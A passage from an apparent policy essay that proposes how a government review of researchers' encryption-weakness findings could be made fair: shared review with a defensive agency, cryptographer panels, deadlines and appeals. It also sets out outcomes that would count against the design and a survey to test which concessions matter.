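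It is reasonable to give the NSA a first look at researchers' reports if it isn't the only one looking. The NSA also breaks into foreign communications, so it could be tempted to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it. Researchers would have more reason to trust the process if their report went at the same time to an agency whose job is defence, with a short deadline for a decision. Explaining the decision and allowing an appeal would probably help too, as in the voluntary review of the 1980s.

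The panel should include working cryptographers, some of them with clearances. CIRG could suggest candidates, but its foreign members would need another way to take part, perhaps through their own governments. Foreign employees should at least keep access to results they produced. The government could still limit who joined especially sensitive follow-up work.

Several outcomes would count against this design. If researchers worked for years under a broad, unexplained pause without leaving, leaking or doing worse work, the government would have little need to win their consent. If they ignored even a narrow rule with a deadline and a right to appeal, fairer terms would not be enough to make them comply. If a foreign laboratory published the same attacks within a few months, the design would matter much less than how quickly everyone changed their encryption.

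A survey could test part of this sooner by showing several hundred cryptographers and AI researchers the same imaginary finding and randomly varying who reviews it, how long it stays secret and whether the author can appeal. If approval rose when cryptographers did the review but not when the secrecy was shorter, officials would know which concession to make first. Survey answers don't always predict behaviour, so it would also help to count how many people submit findings voluntarily and how many cryptographers leave the companies covered by the rules.
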